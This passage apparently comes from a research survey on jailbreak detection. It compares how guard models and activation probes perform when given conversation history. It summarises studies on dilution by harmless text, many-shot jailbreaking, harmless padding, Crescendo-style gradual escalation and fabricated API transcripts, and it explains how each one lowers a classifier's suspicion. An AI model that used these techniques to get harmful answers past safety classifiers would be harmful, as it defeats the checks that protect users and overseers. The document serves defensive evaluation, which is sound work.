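| GPT | More compliant | 28.4% | 59.1% |
| Human | Normal | 40.7% | 37.2% |
| Human | More compliant | 68.5% | 69.7% |

Adding the history made the guard much worse on all four collections of artificial attacks and made little difference on the human attacks. The percentages for the human attacks are consistent with a test set of fewer than 90 conversations. If so, the differences amount to one attack in one collection and three in the other. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the guard judged each request before the model replied. Adding the history raised the share of artificial attacks it missed from between 59% and 70% to about 86%, and lowered the share of human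 attacks it missed by two or three percentage points.

This result is stronger evidence than the BAGEL comparison, because a difference in false positive rates can't explain it. Zhang and colleagues don't say why history made the results worse. Llama Guard 3 can take earlier turns as input, but a small model may not use them well. The choice of classifier made more difference than history did. WildGuard, another guard model, judged each exchange without history and missed 4% to 24% of the artificial attacks at the same false positive rate.

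### How many earlier turns to include

A detector can read a window of the last two or three turns instead of a single turn or the whole conversation. It moves the window along as the conversation continues and keeps the highest score. Sheta and colleagues, who compared single turns with joined text as described above, also tested windows of several sizes.

The detector pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the language model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Dangerous requests tend to produce changes in a similar direction, so the detector compares the direction for each new text with the average for known dangerous prompts.

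On Llama 3.1 8B, the results worsened steadily as the window grew. The share of correct rankings fell from 81% with single turns to 79% with two, 76% with three and 74% with seven. At a false positive rate of 10%, the share of attacks caught fell from 51% with single turns to 42% with two and 40% with three.

Long conversations did not need longer windows. In those with at least seven user turns, windows of one or two turns ranked attacks correctly 86% of the time, compared with 74% for the full history. Sheta and colleagues again attribute this to dilution, which can also affect detectors that read the text directly. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that language models detected toxic material best when it made up about a quarter of the input, and did worse when it made up a very small or very large share.

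To correct for dilution, Sheta and colleagues tried several ways of removing the influence of the surrounding context from the three-turn score. These lowered the share of correct rankings from 76% to between 67% and 72%, apparently because they removed some of the warning signs along with the harmless context.

The advantage of short windows didn't carry over to Qwen2.5, where every window from one turn to seven gave between 55% and 57%. A service would therefore have to retest window sizes whenever it changed the detector's underlying model.

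Longer windows also did worse than single turns against gradual attacks. In a test with 149 successful automated attacks of this kind, the three-turn window scored the attack as riskier than an ordinary conversation only 31% of the time. The history given to the detector contained only the user's turns, which stayed polite and formal, while the harmful material appeared in the model's replies. An exchange classifier would have received those replies too.

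### Detectors trained on whole conversations

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on or designed for single prompts, which may explain why they made more errors when given extra turns. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) instead trained a detector on 98,626 labelled conversations. One network summarizes each turn separately. A second network compares the summaries of up to 24 turns and can also use individual words from those turns.

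The test used 14,038 other conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations and missed 7.9% of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, flagged 5.8% and missed 21.7% on the same test.

Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed:

| Version | Harmless flagged | Attacks missed |
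|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Compares turn summaries only | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| Looks back at words only | 3.0% | 21.7% |
| Averages turn summaries | 4.6% | 24.4% |

All four versions received the whole conversation, so the differences come from how they combined the turns. Averaging the summaries more than tripled the missed attacks, which fits the dilution explanation. Comparing summaries without checking the words nearly doubled the false alarms. The researchers found that this version flagged harmless instructional conversations, which, like gradual attacks, move step by step towards something more specific. A nursing student working from general questions towards a particular poison could trigger the same mistake.

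Hu and colleagues didn't test their detector on the current turn alone, so its low error rates don't show how much the history helped. Their tests of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, come closer to measuring this. With only the last four turns, Llama flagged 3.4% of the harmless conversations and missed 63.8% of the attacks. When it checked the whole conversation three times, once each for the user's intent, the potential harm and known attack tactics, and the majority decided, it flagged 3.2% and missed 63.0%. The extra history and more elaborate instructions together made almost no difference.

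The trained detector had an advantage on this test because its training data included many of the same types of attack. For example, both the training and test sets contain artificial conversations with a single malicious turn inserted late, and others that escalate gradually. Hu and colleagues removed duplicated conversations and shared openings and endings, but the detector had still learned how such attacks usually develop.

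*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar advantage for detectors that track the conversation. On SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn dialogues, two such detectors flagged about 7% of the harmless dialogues and missed 2% and 8% of the harmful ones. Two ordinary guard classifiers flagged 12% and 17%, and missed 32% and 39%. However, the four systems may differ in many ways besides their use of history.

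The first message in a conversation has no history, so a conversation-level detector must also work on single messages. *DeepContext* (2026) describes a detector that reads both the context and the current turn. On JailbreakBench, which contains single harmful prompts and harmless ones on similar themes, it achieved an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for Llama Guard 4. This suggests that the detector doesn't depend on context to perform well, even though it uses context in longer conversations.

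### Conversations between people

Researchers studied this question in online discussions before chatbots became common. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2020 study by Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues found no gain from using context to detect toxic comments. It also cites later work suggesting that the detectors were at fault. Context changed 38.3% of human judgements in one dataset. In another, a standard text classifier caught 60.1% of abuse aimed at people's identities, but only 25.3% when recognising the abuse depended on earlier messages.

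Yu and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of dialogues that end with the same words, where one dialogue is harmful and the other is not. A detector that reads only the last message must get one of each pair wrong. Their own detector reads the entire dialogue and scored an F1 of 0.93 at identifying types of harm in their main test. Yet it almost never judged both dialogues in a pair correctly, and it often flagged the harmless one. A detector can evidently score well on an ordinary test set while making little use of the context it receives.

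Harassment is harder to detect in private messages, because friends insult each other as a joke. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on 7,525 Instagram messages that teenagers had received. Human annotators had labelled 40 of these as harassment. The model judged each message using the 50 messages before it as context, then reconsidered any it had flagged.

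The system caught 24 of the 40 harassing messages and wrongly flagged 109 of the other 7,485, a false positive rate of 1.5%. Because harassment was so rare, only 18% of the messages it flagged were harassment. Without the second look, it would have wrongly flagged 156 messages. Toxic-bert, a small classifier that judged each message alone, caught 13 and wrongly flagged 135.

Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that context matters, but the language model is also far larger than toxic-bert, and they never ran the language model without the 50 messages. They had also refined its instructions over dozens of rounds using the same messages they evaluated it on. When they gave toxic-bert whole conversations, it did substantially worse than on single messages.

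The labels were uncertain. The first two annotators agreed 97.2% of the time, but mainly because nearly all the messages were clearly harmless. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.11, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A third annotator settled the disagreements. There were only 40 positive cases, so labelling a few messages differently would noticeably change the share caught.

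### Artificial dialogues and recorded attackers

The false positive rate in a replay depends heavily on where the harmless conversations come from. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a detector, it stopped none of the harmless conversations written by language models, but 13% to 14% of those from WildChat. Sheta and colleagues found a larger gap. Their detector, with thresholds set on artificial conversations, flagged about 91% of real ones.

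Their artificial conversations were mostly two turns long and covered subjects such as cooking and travel. Real users write longer conversations, with role-play, technical instructions and emotional arguments that can resemble attacks. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak templates, which the researchers kept and counted as harmless. The true false positive rate may therefore be somewhat below 91%, but it would still be too high for the threshold to be usable.

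A test set can also overstate how common false alarms are. Semi-benign conversations made up almost half of the harmless ones in Qiu and Li's test. If they made up only 1% of a service's harmless traffic, and each group's error rate stayed the same, the overall false positive rate with history would be 0.45% instead of 22.0%. With only the current turn, it would be 29%. The benefit of history would look even greater, but people who use alarming vocabulary would be stopped just as often as in the test.

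Replay can show that earlier turns contain useful information, at least about the people who wrote those conversations. The attackers among them were trying to get an answer from a chatbot and had no reason to imitate the kind of history that makes a detector less likely to flag a conversation. In the nursing example, a replay would measure how often attackers had coursework in their history before they learned that it helped.

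Attacks that adjust to the model's replies succeed far more often than fixed ones. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against jailbreaks, tested three guard models that use the dialogue history. More than 10% of attacks succeeded with one multi-turn method, and more than 90% with another that adapts during the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee that their system will stop a chosen share of attacks, such as 90%, before a harmful reply reaches the user. They set the detection threshold using a sample of known attacks, and the guarantee holds if later attacks come from the same mix. When they set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested the system on others, it usually reached its target, but not always. An attacker who knows that the detector counts a harmless history in the user's favour can change the mix on purpose.

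## Experiments that add harmless text to what a classifier reads

Replayed conversations can't show how a classifier reacts when someone adds harmless text on purpose. Researchers can test this by comparing the classifier's judgments of the same request with and without added harmless text, so that any difference comes from the addition. In most of these experiments, the added text made guard models more likely to judge both safe and unsafe requests as safe.

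### Wikipedia passages added to a question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A company's chatbot might use this to answer questions from product manuals. A guard model that checks the prompt may then receive the passages along with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the passages change the guard model's judgment.

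The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets. For each question, a keyword search picked the five best matches from about 28 million Wikipedia passages, each at least 1,000 characters long. Five guard models judged every question with and without its passages. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-oss models, which they prompted to act as guards.

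The main measure was the flip rate:

flip rate = judgments that change when the passages are present / all judgments.

Calculating it doesn't require knowing which judgments are correct, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy. When the correct answer is known, a change from wrong to right is a positive flip and a change from right to wrong is a negative flip.

The guard models changed their classification of 3% to 24% of the questions, with an average of 10.9%. On average, 72% of these changes were for the worse, and the share of harmful questions that the models missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 accounted for about half of this rise. It changed its classification of 24% of the questions, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse, so the share it missed rose by about 19 points.

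The search selected the passages using only the words of the question, so they added no evidence about the person asking (in Bayes' rule, their likelihood ratio was 1). They therefore did not justify more lenient classifications by the guard models.

She and colleagues also tested the guard models as exchange classifiers. Eight language models wrote 54,179 replies to the harmful questions. The guard models judged each reply twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its passages. Between 5% and 15% of these judgments flipped, and the average was 8.4%. The replies had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were negative.

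### Fewer false alarms and more misses

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,569 harmless questions from test sets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The guard models flipped about 14% of their judgments on these questions, but only a third of the flips were negative, and most of the others corrected false alarms. A guard model that matched these averages would correct about 94 false alarms per 1,000 harmless questions and add about 46 new ones.

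The passages pushed the guard models' judgments from "unsafe" toward "safe" for both harmless and harmful questions. This corrected false alarms, but it also made the models miss more harmful questions. A test that used only harmless questions would have shown the drop in false alarms but not the increase in missed harmful questions.

A fall in false alarms is evidence that a classifier is interpreting context correctly only if the classifier doesn't also miss more attacks. Developers of a live service could easily misread such a fall, because nearly all their traffic is harmless. They would notice users complaining less about false alarms but might never learn about the extra missed attacks.

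The shift toward "safe" was not universal. In at least one guard model, 57% of the flips on harmless questions were negative, so its false alarms increased. The shift was also much weaker when the guard models judged replies. Among 200 flips that the researchers checked by hand, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". Fifty of the 200 were on replies to harmless questions, and 62% of those were negative. The sample is small, but it suggests that the passages made judgments of replies less reliable but not consistently more lenient.

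She and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the shift. Guard models may have learned to associate informative, harmless text with safe requests. Alternatively, the extra text may make the task more confusing, and guard models may default to "safe" when uncertain. An attacker would benefit most from convincing coursework if the first explanation is right, but almost any clutter would help if the second is.

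*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. It tested three small detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to a model in a document such as an email. The detectors reacted mainly to harmful-sounding words, and placing an instruction in a harmless document either lowered its score or failed to raise it. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of being harmless of at least 99%. If confusion had caused these misses, we would expect scores closer to the middle. However, small classifiers can give extreme scores even when they are wrong, and guard models for misuse may behave differently.

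### What makes the shift larger or smaller

She and colleagues varied the number of passages from one to ten. A single passage was enough to change many judgments, and further passages added few flips. But as passages were added, the flips in two of the guard models shifted toward "safe", which the flip rate alone would not show. With one passage, about 50% of Llama Guard 3's flips and 55% of Llama Guard 4's were negative, so corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. With ten passages, the figures were 75% and 95%.

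Irrelevant passages also changed the guard models' judgments. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia passages, three of the five models changed fewer judgments of harmful questions, but the other two changed more. On replies, random passages lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points in four of the five models. Replacing the keyword search with one that compares meanings reduced flips on harmful questions for every model, but many remained. An attacker may therefore not need to choose the harmless text very carefully.

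Two attempts to fix the problem achieved little. The first had the GPT-oss models reason for longer before giving a verdict, which lowered the larger model's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on replies. The smaller model often used up its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases.

The researchers also rewrote the guard models' instructions to warn that a message might contain retrieved passages, which the models should ignore. All five models then changed fewer judgments of replies, and three changed fewer judgments of questions. However, negative flips made up a larger share of the changed judgments of questions in four of the five models. A service can't assume that a guard model will disregard a harmless history just because it is instructed to.

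### Length and dilution

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested guard models on much longer texts. They first removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several guard models flagged as unsafe. They then placed short harmful and harmless samples among the remaining passages and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 13 guard models, the share of harmful samples caught fell from 76% to 25%, with the stricter setting used for models that had two.

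The average false positive rate stayed near 14%, but the models differed. Nine of the 13 raised fewer false alarms on the longest texts than on the shortest. The other four raised more, which the researchers attribute to invalid verdicts that they counted as errors. The table shows five of the models.

| Guard model | Harmless flagged, 256 words | Harmless flagged, 32,768 words | Harmful missed, 256 words | Harmful missed, 32,768 words |
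|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 21.5% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 81.6% |
| PolyGuard | 32.8% | 22.2% | 8.1% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 44.5% | 92.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 4.3% | 0% | 58.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 18.9% | 20.1% | 16.3% | 31.1% |

On the longest texts, ShieldGemma classified everything as safe, so its false positive rate was zero. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an OpenAI model that reasons before giving a verdict, lost the least accuracy. But reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Nemotron Reasoning, a smaller guard model, went from catching 77% of harmful samples to catching 15%.

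Harmless filler makes a text longer and the harmful part a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues lengthened the text using only copies of the harmful sample, which avoided diluting it. The detection rate fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points with harmless filler. Most of the loss with harmless filler therefore came from dilution.

In six of the models, the researchers found that a likely cause was a drop in attention, the weight a language model assigns to each earlier token when it computes its next output. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the attention on the harmful sample when the model gave its verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also narrowed. Removing the filler raised the share of harmful samples caught from 48% to 70%.

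Dilution could also explain why one passage had such a large effect in the experiment by She and colleagues. If a harmful question is only a sentence long, a passage of 1,000 characters makes up most of the text. Adding four more passages reduces the question's share further, but by less than the first did.

Chen and colleagues tried to reverse the dilution by splitting each text into segments of 64 to 512 words, depending on its length, and flagging the whole text if the guard model flagged any segment. Across the six models, this raised the average F1 from 0.65 to 0.82. The method is the maximum rule applied to segments instead of turns, and it has the same drawback, since the guard model can't use one segment to interpret another. Checking every segment also takes more computation.

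### From documents to chat turns

Wikipedia passages differ from chat history in ways that could affect these results. She et al. put the passages in the same user message as the question, and their original instructions told the guard model to judge that message, so it was somewhat reasonable for the model to judge the passages too. In a conversation, labels separate the earlier turns from the latest one and show who wrote each turn.

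Chen and colleagues came closer to chat by using real WildChat conversations as filler. They reused 800 of the harmful and harmless samples and tested the same six guard models with three kinds of filler:

| Filler | Harmful samples caught, 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Computer code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

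The harmful samples were harder to detect in conversations than in code or Chinese text at all three lengths. Perhaps a harmful request stands out less among other requests and replies than in a block of code. The effect also appeared well before the texts became unusually long, and a detailed chat can easily reach 2,000 words.

Even so, this filler came from unrelated conversations, and the researchers inserted each sample into it to make one continuous text, whereas replay tests keep the turns in their original order. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described above, a small Llama Guard model missed far more artificial attacks when it received the conversation history. Sheta and colleagues gave a larger version, Llama Guard 3 8B, only the user's turns from real conversations. It ranked a random attack above a random ordinary conversation 45% of the time with windows of three turns and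 44% with all the turns joined. Neither result was better than guessing, so a longer history could hardly have made the model less accurate.

Relevant history can also help a classifier by clarifying what a request means, which unrelated filler can't do. Experiments with filler measure the mistakes that irrelevant text causes, but not this benefit. They show that a score may fall after a harmless conversation for reasons unrelated to what the conversation revealed.

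### Probes over long inputs

Harmless text can affect a probe even if the probe scores each token separately, because the main model's internal numbers for a token depend on the text before it. Earlier turns can therefore change a later token's score. Harmless text can also dilute the result when the token scores are combined.

Kramár and colleagues tested this by placing harmful cyberattack requests at the beginning, at the end or near the end of very long collections of code. They trained most of their probes only on shorter inputs. The table compares four of these probes with two Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers.

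| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, learned weights for tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Probe, highest scores | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Probe, highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

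The first probe averages the scores of all the tokens, so nearly a million harmless tokens outweigh the few that contain the attack. The second learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks. If the researchers had tested only harmless long prompts, these two probes would have looked excellent. The last two probes, whose very different false alarm rates on long prompts were described earlier, both caught nearly all the long attacks, because distant harmless text can't dilute a suspicious passage in either design.

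Training on long inputs also helped. After this training, the probe with learned weights missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well on long inputs, but the smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. Some language models can therefore detect attacks in large amounts of harmless text, at least when that text is code and the harmful request is explicit. The short and long attacks came from different sets of requests, so small differences between those columns mean little.

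Averaging over all tokens can fail with much less padding. Adding six to eight harmless sentences caused a probe in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) to miss most harmful prompts, although resetting its threshold restored detection in that test.

Kramár and colleagues also tested multi-turn attacks that began with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually became malicious. The short-window probe missed 26% of these attacks, the averaging probe missed 63%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The short-window probe missed 9% of short attacks, but the two sets of attacks differed in more than their history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless opening. Although this probe had solved the problem of long code, it also wrongly flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

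In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a newer probe that carries a summary of earlier tokens forward and updates it with each new one. They used records of AI agents at work, with separate labels for individual requests, actions and explanations. In tests on artificial sessions, the new probe, the other probes and the language-model classifiers all became less accurate as the amount of text before the labelled part increased, although the new probe remained the most accurate. The researchers caution that the later parts of a session may also differ in content, and only 29 sessions had more than 128,000 earlier tokens.

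They also ran the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. It flagged 0.56% of them, using a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of a harder collection of harmless sessions. A probe with learned token weights flagged 1.62%. In sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the new probe raised fewer false alarms than the other two probes in the comparison.

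## Attacks that work through long or gradual conversations

Long conversations can weaken the assistant's refusals as well as mislead the classifier that checks its answers. Attackers have used them to get answers that the assistant would refuse to give if asked directly. Most studies of these attacks measure only whether the assistant complies, often with no classifier running. On a service that has a classifier, an attack succeeds only if the assistant writes a harmful answer and the classifier then lets it through:

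chance of success = chance that the assistant complies × chance that the classifier misses the harmful answer.

A history discount affects only the classifier, but an attacker may be able to use the same history to influence both.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

During 2023, the amount of text that leading language models could process at once grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to the length of several novels. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker could use the extra space. A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and ends with the question the attacker wants answered. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. In another test, which used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about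 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, from four companies, give the harmful answers.

The attack exploits in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any further training. A model that receives several English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word too. In a many-shot prompt, the pattern to continue is an assistant that always complies. Anil and colleagues found that the attack and ordinary in-context learning improve with more examples in the same way, following a power law:

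−log *P* = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*.

Here *P* is the probability of a particular harmful answer after *n* examples. The left side, which the researchers averaged over many questions, is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how quickly examples take effect, and *K* is the value that the left side approaches as *n* grows.

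If *α* is 0.5, *K* is zero and the harmful answer has a probability of about 2% after 16 examples, the formula gives about 14% after 64 examples and 37% after 256. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher *α*, so they needed fewer examples.

Anil and colleagues tried to remove the effect by training models to give harmless answers to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. They then tested the models on prompts with up to 30. The training raised *C* but hardly changed *α*. If *C* doubled in the example above, the attacker would need four times as many examples to reach each probability, but would still reach it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, concludes that such training "merely delayed" the jailbreak. Removing the effect completely could be difficult, because users rely on in-context learning for harmless tasks.

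Changing the prompt worked better. Anthropic reported that one technique reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, and described the general approach as "classification and modification of the prompt". The paper shows that this result came from modification alone, so it is not evidence that a classifier can detect the attack. The researchers placed a warning before and after each prompt, telling the model that the question might be a trick. They tested this on Claude 2.0 using prompts with 205 examples and requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals instead of warnings reduced the success rate only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not test whether the warnings also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which a service would need to know before adding them to every prompt.

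A history discount would not help this attacker, because the history consists of harmful requests and answers, which should raise the classifier's score. The classifier would need to recognise the pattern in different forms, though, since the attack still worked on the assistant after the dialogue was translated or the speakers were relabelled. The examples didn't have to cover the same subject as the final question, as long as they were varied enough. Guard models can also learn from examples in a prompt, so a many-shot prompt might influence them too, but Anil and colleagues tested the attack only on assistants.

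### Long prompts with harmless content

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the examples need to be harmful. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and ended each with one of 50 clearly harmful questions. Most of the tests used Llama and Qwen models, whose weights are public.

The success rate depended more on the total length of the prompt than on the number of examples, even when the researchers used fewer, longer examples. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Repeating one harmless example many times also worked, as did meaningless text.

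Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. This looks very different from the power law that Anil and colleagues reported, but they tested other models and measured the probability of harmful answers rather than counting successful attacks.

In the main experiments, however, each of these prompts began with an instruction designed to make the model comply. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted, although somewhat less near the maximum length. A classifier could therefore flag the opening instruction even if it found nothing wrong with the thousands of words that followed.

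Safety training may explain why harmless examples worked so well. Harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones against Llama 3.1 8B before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but less effective afterwards. Perhaps the training taught the model to resist visibly harmful examples without teaching it to keep refusing after a long stretch of ordinary text.

Long harmless text can weaken refusals even without a suspicious instruction. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined 80 harmful requests with long, harmless passages on related subjects. The attack's success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but fell from 58% to 54.5% on Mistral 7B.

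A history discount would help this attacker, because the added text looks harmless and is relevant to the request. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the harmful answers that Llama writes. The added text would raise the attack's overall success rate from 2.4% to 5.9%, because Llama complies more often. If a history discount also doubled the classifier's misses to 20%, the success rate would reach 11.8%. The experiments with Wikipedia passages showed that a guard model may become less likely to flag content after harmless text, even if nobody designed it to give a discount.

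Many-shot prompts still worked on some of the models Shah and colleagues tested. They succeeded 50% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, more often than harmless text did, but only 12.5% of the time on Mistral 7B. All these models are small or old by late-2026 standards. He and Li (2026) remark in *For Research Purpose Only* that existing long-context attacks may no longer work on frontier models. Even if they don't, a history discount could help an attacker who had another way around the assistant's refusals, because the harmless text would still lower the classifier's score.

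### Gradual escalation

On 2 April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a paper on Crescendo, an attack that SC Media described as a series of seemingly harmless prompts. The attacker begins with general questions about a subject and builds each later question on the assistant's replies. By the time the request becomes specific, the assistant has supplied much of the conversation and may have accepted some of the attacker's assumptions. *MultiBreak* (2026), which presents a collection of multi-turn attacks, similarly found that prompts that look benign alone can become effective attacks within a dialogue.

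Published success rates for such attacks vary widely, partly because researchers count success differently. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests under three sets of rules. The first gave each attack its original judge (the system that decides whether an answer is harmful) and up to 50 exchanges with the assistant. The second counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed the answer was harmful. The third kept the three judges but limited each attack to ten exchanges, with no restarts. The table shows the success rates on GPT-5.

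| Attack | Original judge | Three judges | Three judges, ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack looked the most effective under its original judge, but other judges rejected most of its apparent successes. Crescendo and X-Teaming did best under the strictest conditions. Both write each message in response to the conversation so far, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance.

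Under the same strict conditions, Crescendo succeeded 67.3% of the time on the older GPT-4o and 18.3% of the time on GPT-5. GPT-5 may be better at refusing, but OpenAI also runs safety classifiers around it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that judges can disagree even more. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of attacks written in less widely used languages as successful, but a language model that assessed the answers counted only 2.7%. Persistence also matters, since the language-model judge counted a 50% success rate when the researchers sent each harmful request 100 times unchanged.

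In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on six of the models, counting Grok with and without reasoning as two models.

| Model | Single message | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
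| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Multi-turn attacks worked much better than single-turn attacks on most of these models, but worse on Nova Micro and two other Amazon models. Conley and Chang used different collections of attacks for the single-turn and multi-turn tests, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. Of five multi-turn strategies, Crescendo-style attacks had the lowest average success rate across the 15 models, at 20.0%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.9%.

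*Death by a Thousand Prompts*, an earlier Cisco study (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight models with public weights. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and reached a success rate of 92.78% on one Mistral model.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might add. Their results therefore measure how often the models gave harmful answers, but not how many of those answers a classifier would have stopped.

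### Detecting gradual attacks

The gradual attacks that Sheta and colleagues could not distinguish from ordinary conversations were Crescendo attacks. They averaged only about three user turns, so a gradual attack doesn't have to be long. Nobody had designed these attacks to evade that detector.

Gradual attacks can look much easier to detect when they follow a template. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two simple classifiers on 500 artificial conversations that escalated over five turns. One flagged every conversation, usually by the second turn. The other flagged 96% only at the fifth turn, when the user made an openly harmful request. The paper attributes the early detections to the wording of the templates, which the classifier could recognise from its training data. By the second turn, these conversations contained only an academic opening and a narrower follow-up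 question, and a student might begin the same way.

Hu and colleagues faced the same difficulty when assembling training data for their detector. The data include 4,986 attacks that start on a harmless topic and take between 6 and 34 turns to reach a harmful one. They note that it is hard to identify the point at which such a conversation turns harmful, so they added harmless conversations that also become steadily more complex, to teach the detector not to treat every progression as an attack.

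A history discount would help an attacker who escalates gradually, because the harmless opening is part of the attack. But a classifier that ignores the history might never flag the attack, because the last message may be a short follow-up that looks harmless without the answers before it. The classifier needs the earlier turns, including the assistant's replies, to recognise what the user is asking for and how the conversation has changed. It can use them to raise the score without lowering it for the harmless opening. Even this fails if the attacker splits the task across separate conversations, because no single conversation then contains the whole progression.

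### Fabricated transcripts

In all these gradual attacks, the assistant wrote the earlier replies, but a classifier may also receive transcripts containing replies the assistant never wrote. Many AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly. The company often keeps no record of the conversation for the model to use, so the software must send the whole transcript again with each new message. The sender can change the transcript or invent it entirely.

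Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker inserts a reply that the assistant never wrote, so that a harmful answer looks like the natural continuation of an earlier exchange. Microsoft tried the attack on 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and reported that it worked against most leading AI systems. The researchers tried each task up to five times, counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the answers by hand. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result doesn't show how newer ones would respond.

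Many-shot jailbreaking also uses an invented transcript. Anil and colleagues point out that the basic version requires API access, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps don't let users insert assistant replies.

Attackers who can invent the transcript have the easiest way to use history to lower the classifier's suspicion. Instead of spending an hour asking nursing questions, they could send a single request containing an hour's worth of invented conversation, including polite replies from the assistant. The service would also have had no chance to check those turns one by one. On an API that accepts any transcript, a harmless history is therefore very weak evidence that the user is honest, though it may still clarify what a message means, as in the example of the dog and the chocolate.

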